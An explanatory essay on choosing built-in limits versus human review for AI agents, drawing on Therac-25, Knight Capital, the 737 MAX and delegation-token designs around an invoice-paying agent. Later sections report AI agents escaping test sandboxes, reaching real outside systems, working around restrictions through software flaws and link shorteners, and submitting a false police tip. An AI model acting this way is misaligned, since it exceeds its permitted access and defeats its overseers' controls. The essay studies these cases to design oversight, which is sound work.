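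Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, eventually worked out with the operator's help that the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after Hager told them to type faster.

After that error was fixed, a different one caused another overdose in Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at exactly that moment.

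The skipped check was a built-in limit, but it was part of the complicated program it was meant to protect against. This matters for agents because nearly all their limits are software too. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back 30 years later, that even in physical machines, software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A limit should therefore be separate from the system it restrains and simple enough to examine, much as Anderson recommended in 1972.

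AECL eventually added an independent monitor for the turntable and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one dangerous pulse. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a monitor in September 1985, before the deaths in Tyler. The new hardware could protect patients from errors that nobody had found yet.

Leveson and Turner blame the accidents not only on software error but also on poor management, the removal of the interlocks, weak engineering practices and unrealistic risk assessments. AECL's 1983 safety analysis, for example, left out programming errors but put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

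It was hard to hold any individual to account. A single programmer had written the software and left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, lawyers could learn nothing about the programmer's training, and the parties settled before the programmer testified. There was also often little evidence. The clinic where the first overdose occurred had disabled the printout of treatment data, and when users later asked for an audit trail, AECL replied that the machine didn't have enough memory.

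### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software flooded the market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

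Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

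When the market opened, the eighth server received orders with this setting on, which started Power Peg. It kept sending small orders long after it had filled the original ones. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Several procedures could have prevented this. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC found that a simple double-check could have averted the event. Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

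After trading began, Knight relied on people to notice the problem and stop it. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

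Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but nothing connected it to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. Growing at an even pace, these positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. That is too fast for a person to react, but software could have reacted in time if it had checked the limit before each order.

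The order names only the company as respondent. The SEC treated the technician's mistake as something Knight should have planned for, and focused on why one missed server could do so much damage. It also criticised Knight for learning too little from earlier mistakes. In October 2011, a trading desk had accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent that mistake, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

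### A limit with a signature

Knight had broken a rule that already required the missing limit. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to reject bad orders before they reach the market. It also makes particular people responsible for those controls, which makes it a useful model for agents:

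| What the rule requires of a broker | What the invoice company could do |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit | Cap the daily total paid to new account numbers |
| Reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | Hold payments above €5,000, and any second payment of the same invoice |
| Keep financial controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | Ensure that neither the agent nor its vendor can change the cap |
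| Review the controls at least once a year and document the review | Try a €5,001 test payment through every route and file the results |
| Have the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply | Have the chief executive sign a statement that the tests took place and the cap held |

The certification means that a senior person has to ask about the limits before anything goes wrong, but it can become a formality, as it did at Knight. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were adequate. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

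The reviews behind those signatures were poor. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just list them, and nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The signature showed who should have known about the missing limit, but it didn't lead anyone to find it. A useful certificate for the invoice agent would therefore record what the company tested, when, and with what result.

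Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss.

Brokers still struggle with these controls. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted certain types of order or failed to reverse temporary increases. Some let an exchange choose their limits or used a vendor's controls without understanding them. The invoice company could also leave a temporary increase in place, for example by raising its cap to pay one genuine €50,000 invoice and forgetting to lower it afterwards.

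FINRA also distinguishes between hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which staff can release after a review. It recommends that staff record why they release an order and that a supervisor check those reasons separately. Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether to let people override a limit.

### Whether a pilot can overrule the aircraft

Airbus builds hard limits into its modern airliners. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's commands go through computers, which in normal operation prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing has traditionally given the pilot the final say. On its 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

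There are good arguments for both approaches. A frightened pilot in an Airbus can pull back fully to avoid a mountain and trust the computers to prevent a stall, which is a sudden loss of lift. A Boeing pilot can exceed a limit in an emergency that the designers never imagined. It's hard to tell from accident rates which approach is safer, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

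A hard limit also depends on accurate information. In 2008, false readings caused the computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. In 2009, the airspeed probes on an Air France A330 became blocked over the Atlantic, and the computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

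An enforcement point for payments has the same weakness. If it checks account numbers against the supplier register and a forger gets a false number into the register, it will approve the forger's invoice. But a payment system has a great advantage, because it can usually stop and wait, while an aircraft has to keep flying.

### MCAS and the pilots Boeing imagined

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push it down. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

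The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the sensor readings on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by about 59 degrees, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

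Boeing classed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, examined that assumption using the preliminary findings on both crashes.

Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded to the movement of the tail, but it hadn't simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have triggered other warnings. On the flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

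Three crews faced this fault, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the captain used a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail, and the crew landed safely. The next crew kept correcting the nose by hand until they lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, but the nose was still heavy. The flight data suggest they reconnected the motor, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

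The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had expected pilots to behave differently from how these crews did, Flight Safety Foundation reports. The FAA had accepted Boeing's assumptions because FAA guidance allowed them. The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA, and asked it to make manufacturers consider all the warnings pilots might face at once.

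It would be unfair to put most of the blame on the pilots, because Boeing's safety assessment relied on them as the last protection against a faulty sensor and Boeing had not tested whether they could do that job. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing also rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. The captain who landed safely shows that human judgement can make up for bad design, but one success does not justify relying on that judgement.

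The most useful lesson for agents is that Boeing set a lower standard for its technology because it trusted a procedure. Its optimistic view of pilots led it to choose a less severe hazard class, which helped determine how reliable the equipment had to be. The invoice company would do the same if it rated its agent as low-risk because a clerk approves the payments, and then decided that the agent didn't need a cap. It should first test whether the clerk catches forged invoices.

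### Why agents are harder to limit

Under the market access rule, a broker's controls check each order's price and size and the broker's total exposure, regardless of why the order was placed. The same approach works for the invoice agent's payments, because each has an amount and an account number that can be checked.

This approach works less well for many other things an agent can do. The Therac-25 had two treatment modes, and its turntable had only three proper positions, so engineers could list the dangerous combinations. SMARS could only send orders. An agent with access to email, a web browser and a company's files can take far more kinds of action, and may combine them in ways nobody planned. FINRA describes agents as acting without predefined rules and warns that they may exceed the authority their users intended. Its advice is much less specific than the market access rule, and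 is mostly a list of questions for firms to consider, such as where to involve a person and how to restrict an agent's actions.

The rules are also harder to state. Unlike "reject any order above this size", a rule such as "do not mislead a supplier" needs interpretation. Safety engineers use the hierarchy of controls to rank physical safeguards above instructions, but it helps only when someone can describe the hazard well enough to build a safeguard against it.

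Agents can also look for ways around a limit. The OpenAI agents in California's lawsuit escaped from a testing environment, while the Therac-25 could not search for another route to its beam. None of the three older systems faced an opponent, either. A forger deceives on purpose and can change tactics after each refusal, which the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX could not do.

An AI agent's failures are also harder to reproduce. Once Hager could type fast enough, he could trigger Malfunction 54 at will. An agent that pays a forged invoice on Monday may reject the same invoice on Tuesday, because language models often give different answers to the same text. Investigators may be unable to repeat the mistake, so they will depend heavily on whatever the company recorded at the time.

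## Choosing a procedure or a built-in limit for each action

The invoice company can't build a limit for everything its agent does or have a person check all of it, so it has to choose a control for each kind of action. Factories have long faced a similar choice between putting a guard on a machine and telling workers to keep their hands away from it.

### How workplace safety ranks controls

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, ranks five ways to protect workers from a hazard, from most to least effective. The last column applies the ranking to the invoice agent.

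| Level | In a workplace | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Don't let the agent make payments |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Let the agent prepare payments for a person to send |
| Engineering controls | Install barriers or ventilation | Make the payment system reject requests above €5,000 |
| Administrative controls | Train workers, rotate jobs, schedule breaks | Put the limit in the prompt, or have a clerk review payments |
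| Personal protective equipment | Hand out respirators and hard hats | Insure against fraud |

The last comparison is loose, because a respirator can prevent an injury while insurance only pays for a loss.

The CDC ranks the first three levels higher because they work without much human involvement. Administrative controls and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and their supervisors. The best engineering controls block a hazard at its source, and users can't modify them. They can cost more to install but tend to cost less to run.

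These reasons apply well to agents. A payment cap works as well at the end of a shift as at the start, whereas the approval studies found that people's attention fades. The CDC also says that a good engineering control shouldn't make the work harder. A flat €5,000 cap would do so if the company has many genuine invoices above that amount, and staff would soon ask for another way to pay them.

The hierarchy ranks controls by their general effectiveness, so it doesn't show which one is best for a particular action. It also works best when the hazard is easy to recognise. A solvent is toxic whoever handles it, but a €50,000 payment may be a serious loss or a routine expense, depending on who sent the invoice.

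### The strongest case for built-in limits

McCann, whose company sells a system of this kind, argues that built-in limits should be the foundation for controlling what agents do. He says different teams usually maintain a system's abilities and its rules on different schedules, so the two stop matching. Some abilities end up with no rule, and some rules, which he calls "theater", cover things the system can't do.

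His example is an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent could still leak confidential data by putting it in a web address and opening that address in the browser, which the filter doesn't monitor. The filter also searches emails for credit card numbers that the agent has no way to obtain.

The invoice company could create such a gap without noticing. Suppose an engineer gives the agent a tool for refunding customers, but the company's payment rules cover only suppliers. The agent would send refunds unchecked, though nobody decided to exempt them.

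McCann uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to argue that adding more filters can't fully close the gap. Rice proved that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a property such as "never pays an unregistered account". The same is true of any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

A short argument shows why:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever pay an unregistered account.
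2. Take any program that makes no payments, such as a long calculation, and add a final line that pays an unregistered account.
3. The new program breaks the rule only if the calculation finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether the calculation ever finishes.
4. No method can do that for every program, as computer scientists have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. So the checker can't exist.

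McCann solves this by separating computing from acting. The agent's code can only describe an action in a structured request, and every request goes through an enforcement point, so no action is beyond the reach of the rules.

### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem is about predicting what an arbitrary program will do. A payment system can enforce a €5,000 limit without such a prediction. When the agent requests €50,000, the system compares the two amounts, which always gives a correct answer. McCann himself relies on this distinction, because his enforcement point examines requests rather than the programs that produce them.

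The theorem is therefore a good reason not to trust a prediction that an agent will always behave, but it doesn't count against a simple check added later. McCann maintains that his kind of control can't be added to an existing system as an extra layer, which is plausible if the aim is to cover everything an agent can do. But the invoice company could take away the agent's bank password and send all its payments through one component, without rebuilding how it handles email.

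A checker can stop every violation without contradicting the theorem if it refuses every program it is unsure about, though it would block some harmless programs. McCann also accepts that the question may become answerable if a company restricts what its programs can do.

Separately, he calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance of at least one unmonitored action in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that each action has an independent 1% chance of being unmonitored. Real gaps are more likely to be particular routes, such as the refund tool, in which case the number of unmonitored actions would depend on how often the agent issues refunds. The company would learn more by listing the routes its agents can take than by estimating a percentage.

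A more serious limitation is that software can determine little from a single request. An email is also a structured request, with a recipient, a subject and some text. Software can easily check whether the recipient is on an approved list, but whether the text would mislead a supplier depends on its meaning, and McCann himself says that no finite set of rules can cover such questions. So the company could send every email through an enforcement point and still be unable to enforce the rule it cares about most.

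### What people can do that a limit can't

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to show that a rule can leave some cases unclear. The ban clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Another philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied with the case of a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone who knows what the rule is for would think it was meant to keep the truck out, and the rule's wording alone doesn't show this.

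Payments raise the same problem. Suppose the boiler fails at one of the company's factories in January, and a repair firm that the company has never used wants €50,000 before it starts work. In the payment system, this request looks just like the forged invoice, because it's large and urgent and the account number is new. But a clerk can phone the factory and ask whether the heating is off.

Some aims also change when a company turns them into exact rules. For example, a company that wants its agent to treat suppliers fairly could require it to reply to every supplier within two days. That rule is easy to check, but the agent could comply by sending useless replies. A person who reads some of the emails can notice this and suggest a better rule.

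Forgers also try to exploit the power to make exceptions. A forger who impersonates the chief executive by email usually asks the recipient to skip the normal process just this once. Human judgement therefore helps most when the person has information that the payment system lacks and the forger doesn't control. A clerk can get such information by phoning the factory, but not by only rereading the invoice.

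### Somebody has to set the limit

Every built-in limit depends on a procedure at some point. For the €5,000 limit, people chose the amount, entered it into the payment system, and can change it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a built-in limit can fail. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with one of its testing partners.

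Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also used automated monitors to check recent evaluations of unreleased models for escapes from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it tests models. The monitors found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox's boundary to reach off-limits outside resources. They did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

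On this evidence, Anthropic's barriers were more reliable than its procedures for setting them up. But the evidence comes from the company's own searches, which can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for the cybersecurity incidents and found three. It acknowledges that this scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

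A built-in limit also changes who has to explain a loss. If a clerk approves a forged invoice, the clerk has to explain why they missed it. If a forged invoice for €4,900 goes through under a €5,000 cap, the payment system worked as intended, so the finance manager has to explain why the cap was €5,000 and why nothing else checked smaller payments. If an engineer raised the cap the week before, the engineer and whoever approved the change have to explain that too.

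The cap makes accountability easier to establish because the company depends on a few decisions about the cap instead of 480 a day. People can make those few carefully, and an auditor can examine each one. The US market access rule for brokers applies the same idea by requiring the chief executive to certify the controls.

The company can also limit changes to the cap, for example by requiring two people to approve each one and making temporary increases expire automatically. But whoever administers the payment system could remove these protections, so the company has to trust someone and should know who that is.

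### Matching the control to the action

The choice between a procedure and a built-in limit for an action depends partly on how precise the rule can be, how bad the harm could be, whether it is reversible, and how much time there is to intervene.

A built-in limit needs an exact rule that software can apply using reliable information. "Pay only account numbers in the supplier register" is exact, and it's useful as long as the register is accurate. Software can't apply "Pay only genuine invoices" in the same way, because nothing in the request proves that an invoice is genuine.

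If the harm could be severe and hard to undo, the company should look for a built-in limit even when the ideal rule isn't exact, because it can often find a stricter rule that is exact. For example, no software can reliably recognise a bad contract, but the company can easily block the agent from sending any email to a supplier's sales department. The agent can still write drafts for a person to send, though this is less convenient.

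If the harm from an action would be small and easy to correct, an instruction and occasional checks are usually enough. A built-in limit takes effort to write and maintain, and it will sometimes block useful work.

Human approval is realistic only if people can keep up with the agent. If the agent makes 50 requests a day that need checking and a clerk has time for about 12, the company has to require approval for fewer requests, slow the agent down or hire more people. At Knight Capital, the unwanted positions grew too fast for anyone to approve or stop each order.

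The table applies these criteria to the invoice agent.

| Action | Likely worst result | Can the company undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices into folders | Someone loses an hour | Yes | An instruction |
| Tell a supplier when to expect payment | Confusion or annoyance | Usually, with another email | An instruction, and a check of some emails |
| Pay up to €5,000 to an account on file | A duplicate or wrong payment | Often, because the supplier is known | Built-in checks on amount and account, and a sample reviewed afterwards |
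| Pay more than €5,000, or to a new account number | A large theft | Rarely | A built-in hold until a person approves |
| Change an account number in the supplier register | Many later payments go to a forger | Only until the next payment | Remove the permission |
| Agree to contract terms | An expensive commitment | Rarely | The agent writes a draft and a person sends it |

The choice is hardest for actions that are severe, irreversible and fast, when no exact rule separates good actions from bad ones. One example is an agent answering journalists' questions during a product recall. The company could limit the agent to statements that a person has already approved. If that made the agent useless, the company should do the job without an agent, which the CDC's hierarchy of controls calls elimination.

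### Ten bad payments a month

The company can compare the controls in euros and hours by assuming some figures. Suppose that 10 of its 10,000 monthly payments would be bad if nobody intervened. Eight are for €2,000 and two for €50,000, a total of €116,000. Suppose also that 300 legitimate invoices exceed €5,000, which is more than the earlier example of human approval allowed for, that each review takes two minutes, and that reviewers never refuse a legitimate invoice.

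If a clerk reviews every invoice, the work takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours. Suppose that, with so many to review, the clerk catches 60% of the bad ones by value. The remaining 40% cost the company €46,400.

A €5,000 cap with no exceptions blocks both €50,000 payments but lets through the eight small ones, which cost €16,000 in total. It also blocks all 300 legitimate large invoices.

The company could instead have people review only payments above the cap, which means 302 reviews and about 10 hours of work. Suppose the reviewers catch 90% of the bad invoices because they have fewer to read. They still miss an average of €10,000 a month in bad invoices, bringing the total loss to €26,000.

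| Method | Average monthly loss | Review time | Legitimate invoices blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | €116,000 | None | 0 |
| Review everything, catching 60% | €46,400 | 333 hours | 0 |
| Cap alone | €16,000 | None | 300 |
| Cap, with review above it catching 90% | €26,000 | 10 hours | 0 |

The cap alone has the smallest loss, but only because the table leaves out the cost of blocking 300 legitimate invoices. It saves €10,000 compared with the cap and review, or about €33 per blocked invoice. A late fee or an angry supplier could easily cost more than that. Staff would probably pay the 300 invoices by hand, so people would still be checking large payments, perhaps with no agreed procedure.

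With the cap and review, the loss depends heavily on the share *r* of large bad payments that reviewers catch. The loss is €16,000 + (1 − *r*) × €100,000, which is below €46,400 only if they catch more than about 70% (*r* > 0.696). If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the loss would be €102,400.

The 70% threshold doesn't include the cost of the reviewers' time. Suppose they catch 60% under either method. Reviewing everything saves an extra €9,600 but takes 323 more hours, so the company gains about €30 for each extra hour. If an hour of a clerk's time costs more than that, the cap with review is the better choice. Reviewers could also spend ten minutes on each large invoice instead of two, which would take about 50 hours in total and should improve the catch rate.

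The company would do better with the rule suggested earlier, which also holds payments to new account numbers. Suppose the eight small bad payments all go to such accounts, along with 100 legitimate payments of €5,000 or less. The company would then have to review 410 payments, which would take nearly 14 hours. At a 90% catch rate, the monthly loss would fall from €26,000 to €11,600, a saving of €14,400 for less than four extra hours of work.

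These figures only illustrate the method. The company would have to measure its own catch rate, for example by adding forged invoices to the queue, and estimate how many bad payments it faces. It should also consider how likely a large loss is, because a small company might not survive losing €100,000 in one month, even if its average loss looked acceptable. With two large bad payments a month and a 90% catch rate, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

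### Why a cap needs a running total

The calculation assumes that forgers don't react to the cap. If they learn about it, they can split each €50,000 invoice into ten invoices for €5,000. None of these exceeds the cap, so neither the cap nor the reviewers would stop them. The monthly loss would return to €116,000, although the company would still spend 10 hours on reviews.

The running total for each new account number, described earlier, closes this gap by holding the second €5,000 payment to the same account. Its details matter:

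- **The period should move with the date.** The total might cover the last 30 days, for example. If it returns to zero on the first of each month instead, a forger can collect €5,000 on 31 January and another €5,000 the next morning.
- **The system should reserve the money before it pays.** If two requests arrive together and both see a total of zero, both will pass. The system should add the first amount to the total before it considers the second, then remove it if the payment fails.
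- **The company also needs a total across all new accounts.** A forger with ten bank accounts could send one invoice from each and never exceed the limit for any of them.
- **Established suppliers need higher limits.** A regular supplier that sends three €2,000 invoices a month would otherwise trigger a review every month.

People have to choose each of these settings, and a wrong choice may go unnoticed for a long time because most payments will still look normal.

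### Why Anthropic took its tests offline

Anthropic faced a similar choice of controls in October 2026, after its models had acted in unintended ways on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
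- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

In one of them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

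Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The link-shortening cases matter for the design of built-in limits because a shortened link hides its destination. A tool that checks only the address it receives could open a page it should block, so it would also have to check the final address.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, a model can't submit a form on a live website, whereas training can only make it less likely to submit one it shouldn't.

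The criteria above support this decision. It is hard to write an exact rule for which forms are sensitive, because a newsletter sign-up and a murder tip can use the same kinds of fields. Anthropic also can't count on withdrawing a form once a model has sent it, and nobody can watch every page that a large number of agents visit. However, offline tests can't fully show how Claude behaves on live websites. The suspension also applies only to evaluations, though some of the unintended actions took place during internal use.

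*Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic will keep its AI evaluations disconnected from the internet until it can guarantee control of its agents. No software can test for that, so people at Anthropic will have to decide when to reconnect and be ready to justify the decision. Until then, somebody has to keep checking that the evaluations are offline, because Claude was also told in the earlier cybersecurity tests that there was no internet access.

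## Recording who authorised an action and what the agent did

If the invoice agent signs in to the payment system with the finance manager's password, the log will show that the manager sent the missing €50,000, even if the manager was in a meeting at the time. However good its controls are, the company can't account for a payment if its records don't distinguish a person from the software acting for that person.

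### Why a borrowed password breaks the link

A login supports accountability only if a single person or program uses it. Yet according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, people now commonly give their passwords to agents. The log would then look the same whether a manager or the manager's agent made a payment, so an honest manager could be blamed for the agent's payment, and a dishonest one could pay a friend and blame the agent.

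API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to call another, aren't much better. Anyone with a copy can use one, and people often leave copies in settings files and logs. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, compares these keys with OAuth, which lets a user give an app limited access, such as permission to see a calendar, without handing over a password. The survey concludes that an agent destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable if it simply replays its user's OAuth token or relies on a broad permanent key.

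An agent that uses a person's login also misleads the service it signs in to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine an agent that signs in to a medical portal as a doctor. The portal opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using the video and adds a routine caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the agent had identified itself and its limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

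NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The company then needs a way to show what that person allowed the agent to do.

### A delegation token, field by field

South and colleagues propose a delegation token for this purpose, based on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and may share a public key with anyone. The private key produces a signature for one exact document, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the document. If someone changes even one character of the document, the check fails.

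The finance manager first logs in to the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts, and registers the agent there. The manager and the agent each have an identity token, and the manager signs a delegation token that refers to both. The table follows South and colleagues' design, with invented values for the invoice agent.

| Field | Value for the invoice agent | What the payment system learns |
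|---|---|---|
| Who is delegating | A hash of the finance manager's identity token | Which employee granted the authority |
| Who may act | A hash of the agent's identity token | Which agent may use it |
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that are due | What the agent is supposed to be doing |
| Scope | Payments up to €5,000, to accounts in the supplier register | Whether this request is within the limits |
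| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | Whether the authority still applies |
| Revocation address | A page on the company's identity server | Whether the manager has cancelled it early |
| Audit address | The company's log server | Where to report what the agent did |
| Signature | Made with the finance manager's private key | Whether anyone has altered the other fields |

The log can now record that the invoice agent requested a payment on the finance manager's authority, and under which token. But the token can't enforce its own limits, so the payment system has to read the scope and refuse a €50,000 request. If it checked only the signature, the request would go through. Revocation also depends on the payment system. If it checks the revocation address once an hour, a manager who cancels the token at 9.15 may not stop the agent until 10.15.

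Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief could use one. The August post recommends short-lived tokens and describes a method that requires the holder to prove it has a matching key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers.

If an agent pays invoices at three in the morning, the manager won't be awake to sign a new token each night. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a design called AgentBound, in which the owner signs a long-lived "standing delegation". This sets the agent's maximum scope, schedule and final expiry date, but nobody can use it directly to make a payment. Before each run, the system uses it to create a short-lived token that refers to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the manager tightens the rules on Monday afternoon, that night's run will follow the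 new rules.

### How authority shrinks from one agent to the next

An agent that hands work to another agent can issue a token of its own. Suppose the invoice agent passes some small invoices to a second agent, which passes the foreign ones to a third:

| Who delegates to whom | Largest payment | Total | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager to invoice agent | €5,000 | €20,000 | 6 p.m. |
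| Invoice agent to small-invoice agent | €1,000 | €4,000 | Noon |
| Small-invoice agent to foreign-invoice agent | €500 | €1,000 | 11 a.m. |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires that each limit in the chain be no higher than the one before it, and that the receiving system check the whole chain. If the small-invoice agent, whose own limit is €1,000, signed the last token for payments of €2,000, the payment system would have to refuse it even though the signature was genuine.

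Comparing each token with its parent doesn't limit the total an agent can grant. The invoice agent could give two other agents €15,000 each, and both tokens would be below its own €20,000 limit while together allowing €30,000. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which a new grant must fit within the issuer's remaining authority. Its budget measures computing effort, but the same rule would work for euros if the system deducted each grant from the issuer's total as soon as it was made. The design also lets only people create agents, so every agent can be traced back to a person.

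Companies can't yet buy this as a standard feature. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that outsiders can verify. At a November 2026 meeting of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, identifying agents was still a recurring challenge, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

NIST spent 2026 working on the problem but has not issued a standard. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation and how to make its logs tamper-proof. In August, Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that they had received more than 600 formal responses. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*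 (Booth, 2026) in October, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. The project starts with agents inside a company and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The invoice company can therefore use OAuth within its own systems now, but should expect to negotiate separate arrangements with its suppliers.

### What a signature proves

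A valid signature proves that a particular private key was used to sign this exact text, but not that the finance manager was the one who used it. If the agent runs on the manager's laptop with the manager's permissions, it may be able to use the key to sign its own authorisation. Keeping the key on a separate device that someone has to touch to sign makes this much harder.

A signature also does not prove that the manager read the text, understood it or wanted the result. South and colleagues suggest that a user describe permissions in ordinary language and have a language model turn them into exact rules, which the user then reviews. In their example, an agent may open one project's folders but not the financial ones. If the model misses a financial folder with an unclear name, and the user signs without noticing, the user will have given valid permission for access they meant to refuse.

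Non-repudiation is security engineers' term for evidence that stops someone from credibly denying an action. NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines this evidence. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a signature on each approval would have shown only that they clicked.

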